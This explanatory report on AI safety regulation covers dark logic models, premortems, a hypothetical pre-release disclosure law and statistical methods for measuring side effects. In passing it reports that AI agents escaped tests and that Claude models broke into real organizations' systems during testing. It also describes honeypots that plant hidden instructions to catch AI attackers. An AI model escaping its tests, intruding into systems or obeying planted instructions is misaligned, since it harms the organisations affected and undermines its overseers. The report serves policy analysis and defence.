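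Anyone applying such a case to AI should ask whether the people in it resemble those the AI measure would affect, whether they stand to gain or lose in similar ways, whether they can change tactics in response, and whether the harm would come about through the same steps.

The youth programs do badly on all four. The ten-year-olds in Somerville weren't competing for a market or looking for loopholes in their counselors' rules. The programs show the value of comparing participants with non-participants, but they provide almost no evidence about how an AI company would respond to a law.

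The surgical report cards in New York and Pennsylvania are a much closer comparison. Surgeons and AI developers can both lose customers over a bad published result, and both can avoid one without doing better work, surgeons by turning away very sick patients and developers by choosing easy tests. Turning away a patient can harm that patient directly, but choosing an easy test does harm only if a harder one would have found a danger and someone would have acted on it.

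People's ability to adapt to a measure matters most when the measure is aimed at attackers, who study safeguards in order to get around them. Drivers who go a little faster because they are wearing a seat belt aren't trying to defeat it. Evidence from cases like this may therefore understate the side effects of a measure that faces deliberate opposition.

### Dark logic models

Public-health planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a program should do good. In 2015, British researchers proposed also drawing a "dark logic" model of how the same program could do harm.

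One of them had led the evaluation of an English youth program that aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. The evaluators recruited 1,637 young people at 27 program sites and 1,087 at 27 similar sites without it. Girls in the program had nearly four times as many pregnancies. The study wasn't randomized, and many participants dropped out, but the evaluators concluded that the program was probably harmful. Since they hadn't considered beforehand how it might do harm, they had no data to test their explanations.

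A planner builds a dark logic model by starting with the ordinary one and asking at each step how people might respond to their actual targets, budgets and rules. The English program's managers had to meet targets for recruiting and keeping participants, but officials paid less attention to whether managers followed its design. Managers could easily meet the targets by taking pupils whose schools would send them during lessons. Those pupils missed school and may have felt labeled as troublemakers.

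The planner then compares the program with earlier ones, ideally including one that worked and one that did harm. A successful American program had resembled the English one but hadn't selected individuals because of their risky behavior, which suggests this selection may have been part of the problem. People who know local conditions can add information missing from the documents. The English managers, for example, could have told the evaluators that they were anxious about their targets and that many saw the program mainly as a source of money for existing work.

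The model should also cover harms unrelated to the program's aim. Stratil (2024) gives the example of wells in Bangladesh that reduced deaths from diarrhea but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful levels of arsenic. Someone who counted only deaths from diarrhea would have called the wells a complete success. Evaluations are often this narrow. When the researchers who proposed dark logic models checked 43 British evaluation plans, 14 didn't mention harm at all. Another 17 would have detected harm only if the program worsened the outcomes it was meant to improve. Only one planned to study how any harm came about.

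Dark logic models have had little validation. Their inventors tried the method on a program they already believed was harmful, which shows that it can explain a failure but not that it would have predicted one. The method can also produce any number of plausible stories, a complaint Hirschman made about the memorandum on child support. One safeguard is to include only steps that an observer could later check.

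### Checklists of possible failures

*Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) sets out seven categories of harm, drawn from cases such as phishing and dating fraud, with a question for each to help planners think of harms they might otherwise miss. The table gives examples based on the paper's cases and possible equivalents for a rule requiring developers to publish dangerous-capability results.

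| Category | Online example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Banned extremists move to other platforms | Developers move risky work to a country without the rule |
| Insecure norms | Users trust any email that gets past a filter | Customers treat a published result as proof of safety |
| Additional costs | Anti-phishing training takes staff away from other work | Testers spend their time writing reports |
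| Misuse | Fraudsters learn from advice on how to spot them | Attackers learn which model would help them most |
| Misclassification | A dating site excludes honest users as suspected fraudsters | A faulty test makes a dangerous model look safe |
| Amplification | An abuser becomes more violent when a victim tries to cut contact | A rival that learns it is behind releases a model too early |
| Disruption | Deleting abusive posts destroys evidence | Developers stop warning each other informally |

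An eighth question is which groups are most at risk. Chua and colleagues note that people planning security measures easily overlook small businesses, which often have no security staff. These businesses would also be among the last to prepare for a danger described in a technical evaluation.

The checklist doesn't rate how likely or severe a harm is. Chua and colleagues demonstrated it on measures against cyberbullying. Their demonstration shows that people can use the checklist, but not that it predicts which harms will occur.

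Osman and colleagues sorted failures into eight types. A measure can do nothing, do the opposite of what its designers wanted, or work while causing a separate harm. It can miss its aim but do some unexpected good, or improve an indicator without improving what people care about, as when a new default adds potential organ donors but not transplants. People can undo the benefit later. For example, office workers accepted a slightly lower default temperature but overrode the thermostat when the reduction was large. A measure can also lack the conditions it needs, or provoke resistance, as taxes on sugary drinks did from beverage companies.

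The thermostat result raises the question, for designers of AI safeguards, of how strict a filter can get before users switch to a model without one. Osman and colleagues also noticed that the same measure often worked for one group and backfired for another. A planner should therefore consider leading and trailing developers separately, since the same test score might reassure one group and alarm the other.

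They also recommend assigning probabilities to the links in a causal diagram. In their simplified example, a country makes organ donation the default, and the share of people on the donor register rises from 20% to 60%. But relatives veto more donations, because being on the register no longer shows that someone chose to donate. The chance of a donation therefore rises only from 14% to 16%. Some of the probabilities in such a diagram may be experts' guesses, but writing them down shows which guess matters most.

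### Premortems and war games

Even with a good checklist, people may hesitate to criticize a plan that their boss or a minister supports. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized a remedy called the premortem in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered the whole list. The team uses the list to improve the plan.

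For a disclosure law, the leader might say that two years have passed and a company has released a dangerous model because of something it read in a rival's results. The exercise would work better if it included people who know how developers and attackers think. Guest and colleagues similarly advise funders of alignment work to consult outside experts and have a team formally look for ways a project could do harm.

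The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, so it couldn't show whether those reasons were right. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to review a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real faults.

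In a premortem, one group imagines how everyone else will react, whereas in a war game different people play the rival, the attacker and the regulator, and respond to one another's moves. Some evidence suggests that this kind of role-play improves predictions. Kesten Green gave people descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute and a company takeover, and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. In results published in 2005, game theorists were right about 30% of the time, little better than guessing. When students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time. But AI policy has no short list of outcomes, and Green's conflicts may have been unusually suitable for role-play.

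War games about AI have no comparable record. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run AI companies and governments as the technology advances. In 2024, its organizers described lessons from 43 games and stressed how destabilizing races between players could be. Real companies might race too, or the players might have raced because they expected AI companies to.

Organizers can also distort a game to protect a plan. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the simulated US fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers put the ships back into play and later restricted his tactics. A ministry that tests its own bill in a war game has to leave the people playing attackers and rivals free to win.

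Computer simulations can repeat a game thousands of times, but the results depend on how the simulated players behave. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive. Newer models may behave differently, so they would need the same comparison before anyone relied on them to predict a government's reaction.

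### A rule to publish results before release

Suppose a law requires large frontier developers to publish the full results of their dangerous-capability evaluations 30 days before they release a model. Existing American laws require only a summary at release. The new law is meant to help outside experts notice dangers the developer missed, give defenders time to prepare, and lead the developer to fix the model or postpone its release.

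A rival's reaction to published results does harm only if the results contain something the rival didn't know, the rival can bring forward a release, and it skips a test or safeguard in its haste that would have prevented harm. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the previous one has happened, all three happen after 1% of publications. These figures are invented, but estimating each step separately shows where a change to the rule would help. For example, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulations could set a minimum testing time before release. This would make the last step less likely without hiding anything from the public, though it wouldn't bind developers outside the law's reach.

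The table applies the same method to the main groups that might react.

| Actor | Harmful response | Conditions it needs | Early sign | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Releases a model sooner with less testing | The results are news, and a model is nearly ready | Release dates move forward after publication | Minimum testing time; simultaneous publication |
| Developer that publishes | Chooses easier tests | It controls the tests, and nobody repeats them | Outside testers get higher danger scores | Confidential filing of full methods with a regulator that can repeat tests |
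| Attacker | Chooses the most helpful model or copies the testers' methods | The attacker can get access and bypass safeguards | Users paste the results into requests for help | Coarse thresholds; no published methods; delay for repairs |
| Foreign government | Steals the model or starts a similar program | The results prove that something new is possible | Attempted break-ins increase after publication | Confidential filing; stronger security before publication |
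| Regulator or customer | Drops its own checks | It mistakes publication for proof of safety | Contracts require published results but no particular score | A clear statement of what the tests didn't cover |

Regulators need to start recording these signs before the law takes effect, or they won't know what has changed. Even then, a sign is only a reason to investigate, because it may have another cause. A rival might release a model sooner because training finished early, and break-ins might be increasing everywhere.

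### What each design change costs the public

Confidential filing addresses several of these responses, but it reduces public accountability the most. If only a regulator sees the full results, journalists and independent researchers can't tell whether the regulator missed a danger or chose to ignore one. Filing early also achieves little unless the regulator has enough staff to read the results and the power to act within 30 days.

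Confidential filing can cause fewer side effects than full publication but still do less good overall, because outsiders can no longer check the filings. Suppose full publication prevents 10 incidents and causes 5, while confidential filing prevents 5 and causes 1. Filing has the lower offset ratio, but it prevents a net 4 incidents, compared with 5 for publication. Letting vetted outside researchers read the filings would restore some of the lost checking, although the regulator would then choose who checks its work.

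Withholding test results until release day denies rivals advance notice, but it leaves the public no time to object before the release. Waiting another 90 days would give the developer time to repair weaknesses, but customers would be using the model without knowing what the tests had found. The law should set a fixed deadline for publishing the results. If developers could wait until they had repaired everything, they could keep embarrassing results secret by leaving a fault in place.

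With coarse thresholds, the public learns only whether a model has reached a dangerous level. If that level is a score of 50, a model that scores 10 looks the same as one that scores 49, so outsiders can't see danger approaching or judge whether the threshold is in the right place. An intermediate warning level, perhaps at 40, would restore some of this information. Even with coarse results, attackers can still learn which models have reached the dangerous level.

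Withholding the testers' prompts and training methods would hinder attackers more, but it would also prevent independent researchers from repeating the tests. The public would then have to trust the developer's account unless the regulator or an outside tester repeated the tests and published a verdict.

Under simultaneous publication, a regulator collects every developer's results and publishes them on one day, perhaps once a quarter, so no developer sees a rival's results early. But if filings arrive evenly through the quarter, the public waits six and a half weeks on average, and some models may already be on sale by then. Joint publication would make it easier to compare developers' safety. It would also show each developer how close its rivals were, which could make a close race more dangerous if a small lead is likely to decide it.

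A reasonable first version of the law would combine several of these changes. It would require developers to test for a minimum time and file full results and methods with a regulator 30 days before release. The public would get threshold results on release day and, by a fixed later date, everything except material that attackers could use directly. The public would still lose the chance to object before release, which is easier to accept if the regulator can delay a dangerous model and must explain its decision afterwards. If the regulator can't delay release, public pressure may be the only way to stop it, and full publication 30 days ahead could be worth its side effects.

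## Measuring side effects after a measure takes effect

Some developers would shorten their tests and some attackers would change their methods even without a law like this, so a regulator looking for side effects has to measure these changes after the law takes effect and estimate how much of each the law caused. The evidence would be convincing if testing times or attacks changed more among the people the law affects than among similar people it doesn't affect. A record of someone's reasons, such as a message that sets an earlier release date because of a rival's published results, would make the evidence stronger still.

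### What to measure

No single organization holds all the data, and every indicator can mislead.

| Concern | Indicator | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Days of outside testing before release | Developers and their testers | The same number of days can cover very different amounts of testing |
| Competition | Time between releases | Anyone, from public announcements | Minor updates look like new models |
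| Competition | Safety staff and computing power | Developers | Companies can relabel existing work as safety |
| Misuse | Attacks on real organizations | Security companies, police and victims | Better detection looks like more attacks |
| Misuse | Attacks on honeypots | The researchers who run them | Skilled attackers avoid or recognize decoys |
| Misuse | Discussion in criminal forums | Security companies and university archives | Sellers exaggerate, and serious groups talk in private |
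| Misuse | Share of incidents involving each model | Developers, regulators and incident databases | Popular models appear more often |

The number of days outside testers get with a model is the most direct sign of whether competition is cutting into safety work. But Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that testers often share one connection to a model, with a cap on requests, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. A month under a tight cap may achieve less than a week without one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that during a longer test, the developer may change the model so much that the version it releases differs from the one the testers saw.

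The count of days should cover use inside the company as well as public release. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one company said outside testers finished only after its own staff were widely using the model, while another said its outside testers finished before wide internal use began. At either company, a model that can break out of a test can do harm long before customers get it.

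Release dates are public, but someone has to decide what counts as a new model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive of benchmark results to estimate how many months pass between one developer's advances. It leaves out benchmarks with many entries from variants of the same model, which would make progress look faster, and benchmarks on which the leading developers already score near the maximum, which would make it look slower.

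Data on staff are much scarcer. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research, only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Even complete answers would need to be compared with total staff, since a company can double its safety team while tripling the rest of its workforce.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose publishing two durations for each new generation of a model: how long the developer took to build it, and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined beforehand. They don't treat any particular ratio of the two as safe, and are more interested in "review debt", meaning serious findings still unresolved when the developer moves on to the next model. They expect developers to game both durations as soon as they matter, for example by starting the building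 clock late, so they want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs. They say a developer can publish these figures without disclosing capability information. But rivals can see from the building time how fast the developer is moving, so it might be better to file that figure confidentially.

### Honeypots, forums and the share of misuse

Since honeypots have no legitimate users, nearly everyone who connects to one is attacking or looking for a target. Researchers can leave identical decoys running for months and compare the traffic before and after a warning or publication. Unlike police figures, these counts don't depend on victims noticing and reporting attacks.

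Researchers can also use honeypots to detect AI attackers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, set up decoy servers containing hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple program would ignore. It also checked how quickly each visitor replied, since a model answers faster than a person. In about three months the servers recorded more than eight million attack attempts, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents. With numbers that small, a rise from eight to twelve could easily be chance. Honeypots are therefore useful for tracking common automated attacks but not rare ones, and they can't detect either fraud or work on a pathogen.

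Researchers should record when attacks happen as well as how many there are. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, full disclosure made attacks happen earlier without changing their total number, so a yearly count would not have shown the effect.

Criminal forums can provide earlier signs of misuse, because people discuss a method before they use it. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects forum posts and shares them with researchers. If more posts mention a model after its developer publishes a warning, the warning may have drawn attention to the model, but news coverage or a price cut could also explain the increase. Posts that quote the warning are better evidence of its effect, and posts that share working results based on it are better still.

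Comparing models by their share of incidents requires adjusting for how much each model is used. Suppose one model accounts for 80% of all AI use and 40% of known misuse. The other models account for 20% of use and 60% of known misuse, so their rate of misuse per use is six times as high. After a developer tightens its safeguards, a regulator should also check the total number of incidents across all models, since a falling share for one model may only mean that attackers have switched to another.

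### Estimating what would have happened anyway

An event study tests for unusual behavior just after a particular kind of event. To test whether published evaluations lead rivals to release models sooner, a researcher could list every publication and count the rival releases in the next 10 days. If a developer has five rivals that each release a model every 100 days on average, chance alone would produce about 0.5 releases per window. At least one release would occur by chance in 39% of windows, so a single release soon after a publication is weak evidence of an effect. Over 20 publications, chance would produce about 10 releases, and 16 or more only about 5% of the time, so 16 would deserve an investigation.

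Developers often publish evaluations on the day they release the model, so a rival may be reacting to the model rather than the evaluations. Comparing planned with actual release dates would be more informative than counting releases. The plans that developers file with the EU's AI Office may include some of these dates.

An interrupted time series uses the trend before a measure to predict what would have happened without it. A simple version is

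testing time = a + bt + cD + dD(t − t₀),

where t is time, t₀ is the date the law starts, and D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend. Suppose testing time had been falling by two days a quarter and stood at 60 days when the law began. The trend predicts 52 days a year later. If the actual figure is 45, the law might explain seven of the 15 days' fall, but not all of them. A frightening incident or a much stronger rival model in the same year could explain the seven days too.

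Difference-in-differences deals with shared events like these by adding a comparison group. In the following invented example, a disclosure law covers some developers but not others.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 60 days | 45 days | −15 |
| Other developers | 60 days | 50 days | −10 |
| Difference | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Testing time fell in both groups, perhaps because models were improving faster. If it would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without the law, the law caused only the additional five-day fall among the covered developers. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the groups to start at different levels. Nobody can observe what the covered developers would have done without the law, so researchers check whether testing time changed similarly in both groups in earlier years.

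*How to Disclose?* (2026) applies this method to Kickstarter's August 2023 rule that creators must explain how they use AI in their projects. A crowdfunding site has thousands of projects to compare, while a study of frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen companies, all watching one another.

### Why the five-day estimate could be wrong

The baseline should come from before anyone expected the law to pass, because developers usually know about a law months before it starts and may change their testing early. Suppose the covered developers in the example tested for 65 days until the legislature passed the law, then cut this to 60 so that they could release models before the duties applied. Their full reduction is then 20 days, and the estimated effect doubles to 10. If they had instead lengthened their tests from 55 to 60 days to have something respectable to publish, their full reduction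 would be only 10 days, the same as the other developers', and the estimated effect would be zero.

Spillover between rivals is a more serious problem, because it is the side effect a regulator would most like to detect. If the covered developers release sooner, the others may hurry to keep up. Suppose four days of the 10-day fall among the other developers were a reaction to the law, so their testing time would have fallen by only six days without it. The law then cut testing by nine days at the covered developers and four at the others, but the simple comparison shows a cut of only five. If both groups reacted equally, the comparison would show no effect even if the law had set off a race.

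With so few developers, one company can also decide the result. Suppose there are five in each group, with these changes in testing time:

| Group | Change at each developer, in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | −40, −15, −10, −5, −5 | −15 |
| Other | −20, −15, −10, −5, 0 | −10 |

Leaving out the developer that cut 40 days reduces the covered group's average fall to 8.75 days, which is smaller than the other group's. Of the 252 ways to choose which five of the 10 developers to call "covered", 88, or 35%, give that group an average fall at least five days larger than the other group's. A regulator shouldn't repeal a law because of a gap that chance could produce this easily.

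Counting more models per company adds less information than it seems to, because the same managers make all of a company's release decisions. A few more years of data would help more, but the technology and the law may both have changed by then.

### Laws that start at different times

If several states adopt similar laws in different years, researchers can repeat the comparison at each start date. The laws of New York and Illinois, for example, take effect a year after California's. An unrelated event might coincide with one of the dates but probably not with all of them.

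These dates would be more useful if each law covered different companies. A frontier developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't test the model for 45 days in New York and 50 in Texas. By January 2027 the large developers will also have been under California's law for a year, so the comparison can measure only what the newer laws add, such as a shorter deadline for incident reports. California's start date is also not quite exact, because some of the law's provisions take effect later, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes.

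Researchers could also compare companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. But few frontier developers are near it, and smaller developers may differ in other ways, such as having less money for tests.

The laws may also have changed companies' behavior too little to measure. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. If so, the benefits and side effects of these duties are probably small, and a study of a dozen companies could easily miss them.

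### More reports from the same number of incidents

A reporting duty can raise the number of recorded incidents even as the true number falls, and one company's disclosure can similarly raise the number another company records. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, after OpenAI described how its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Those incidents had happened before the search, but anyone who dated them by when they became public would see a burst of accidents after OpenAI's disclosure and might blame the disclosure for it.

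Incident databases should record when each incident happened, when the developer found it and when the developer reported it. Under California's law, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That office could therefore keep all three dates.

Comparing two separate lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. In an invented example, developers report 20 incidents in the year before a law, journalists find 20, and five are on both lists. The journalists found a quarter of the incidents that developers reported. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there were about 80. In the year after the law, developers report 50, journalists find 21, and 15 are on both lists. The journalists found 30% of the reported incidents, so by the same method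 the estimated total fell to 70, even though the number of known incidents rose from 35 to 56.

This works only if the lists are independent. If journalists get their stories from the developers' reports, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Serious incidents are also more likely than minor ones to reach both lists, so it is better to estimate each level of severity separately. Honeypots and insurance claims provide another check, since a new duty on AI developers doesn't directly change how often either records an attack.

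### What researchers had measured by December 2026

By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an estimate of how much any AI safety law or policy had changed testing times, release dates or misuse at frontier developers. Researchers had published several measurements of transparency and testing, but none isolated the effect of a law or policy.

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Part of this fall may come from changes to the index. It added new companies and revised its criteria for the first time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. New companies can't explain the whole decline, because Meta was already in the index and its score fell from 60 to 31. California's law hadn't yet taken effect, so these scores can't show what happened after it did.

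The Future of Life Institute's index covers the first months of California's law, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Compared with the previous edition, the overall grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, Meta's rose, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. Grades fell at both American and Chinese companies, so an American law isn't an obvious cause. The index also added two indicators, one on military use. Its reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause, some citing what competitors might do. This suggests that competition weakens commitments, but it doesn't show that a safety measure made competition worse.

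*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after study of a law. Zhu checked whether readers could identify changes to developers' safety frameworks from each company's own account of the revision. Across eight revisions, readers couldn't identify 252 of 392 important changes (64%). In about half of these cases, the account named the general type of commitment but not what had changed. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them, with 70% of weakenings unidentified compared with 52% of strengthenings.

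In the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, 60% of the changes were unidentified, compared with 67% in the five revisions afterwards. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused the rise. Most of the apparent rise comes from comparing different companies, since only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.

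Data on testing times are even more limited. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the writer miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed, then spot-checked the results. The table lists some of these periods.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
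| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The last two rows come after SB 53 took effect, and their testing periods are shorter than most of the others. But the testers differ, and many periods remain undisclosed. AISI had much less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, while the American government's testers had one week with each. A researcher with data from only one of these institutes would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

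Testing time also seems to have been falling before the American laws existed. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (April 2025) reported complaints from eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as employees or outsiders. They said they now had "just days", while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. Attributing the whole difference between 2023 and 2026 to disclosure laws would ignore the earlier decline.

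In Europe, the more obvious problem is that a measure may not have worked. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most outside tests. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released weeks after the code's duties began. This suggests that the code hadn't yet lengthened the tests, but it gives no reason to think the code had shortened them.

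### What to record, and when to change a measure

Regulators should start collecting data at least a year before a measure begins, and preferably before developers expect it. For each model, they need the dates when training ended, staff began using the model widely, each outside tester started and finished, and the developer planned to release it. They need to know which version the testers saw, how many requests the testers could make, and why any planned date changed. To measure misuse, regulators should keep honeypots running with the same settings and ask developers to note any change in how they detect abuse.

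In California, regulators will have to reconstruct most of this from developers' own files, though the duty to keep unredacted copies of published documents will help slightly. In New York and Illinois, a regulator that began in December 2026 would have only weeks before the laws took effect.

The regulator should also publish its method of analysis in advance, including what result would lead it to change the rule. Otherwise, supporters and opponents can each choose the comparison that suits them after seeing the data.

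Even when a fall in testing time is well measured, the harm it causes still has to be estimated. Suppose the five days lost in the earlier example let through faults that cause two incidents a year, while the law directly prevents four, giving an offset ratio of 0.5. Now suppose the data are consistent with anything from a 20-day fall to a 10-day rise. If harm is proportional to the days lost, a 20-day fall means eight incidents and a ratio of 2, while a rise means the law prevented additional harm. Proportional harm is a guess, since GPT-4's testers found some worrying abilities only after two months.

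Results this uncertain could justify a small, reversible change, such as adding a minimum testing time to the law. If testing time has really fallen, the minimum would stop the decline, and if it hasn't, developers already meet the minimum and lose little. Repeal should require much stronger evidence because it would also allow the incidents that the law prevents. A reasonable standard would be an offset ratio above 1 even at the low end of the plausible range, a fall in testing time that remains when any one developer is excluded, and records that connect earlier releases to the law. The records matter because repeal won't restore the lost days of testing if the fall has another cause.
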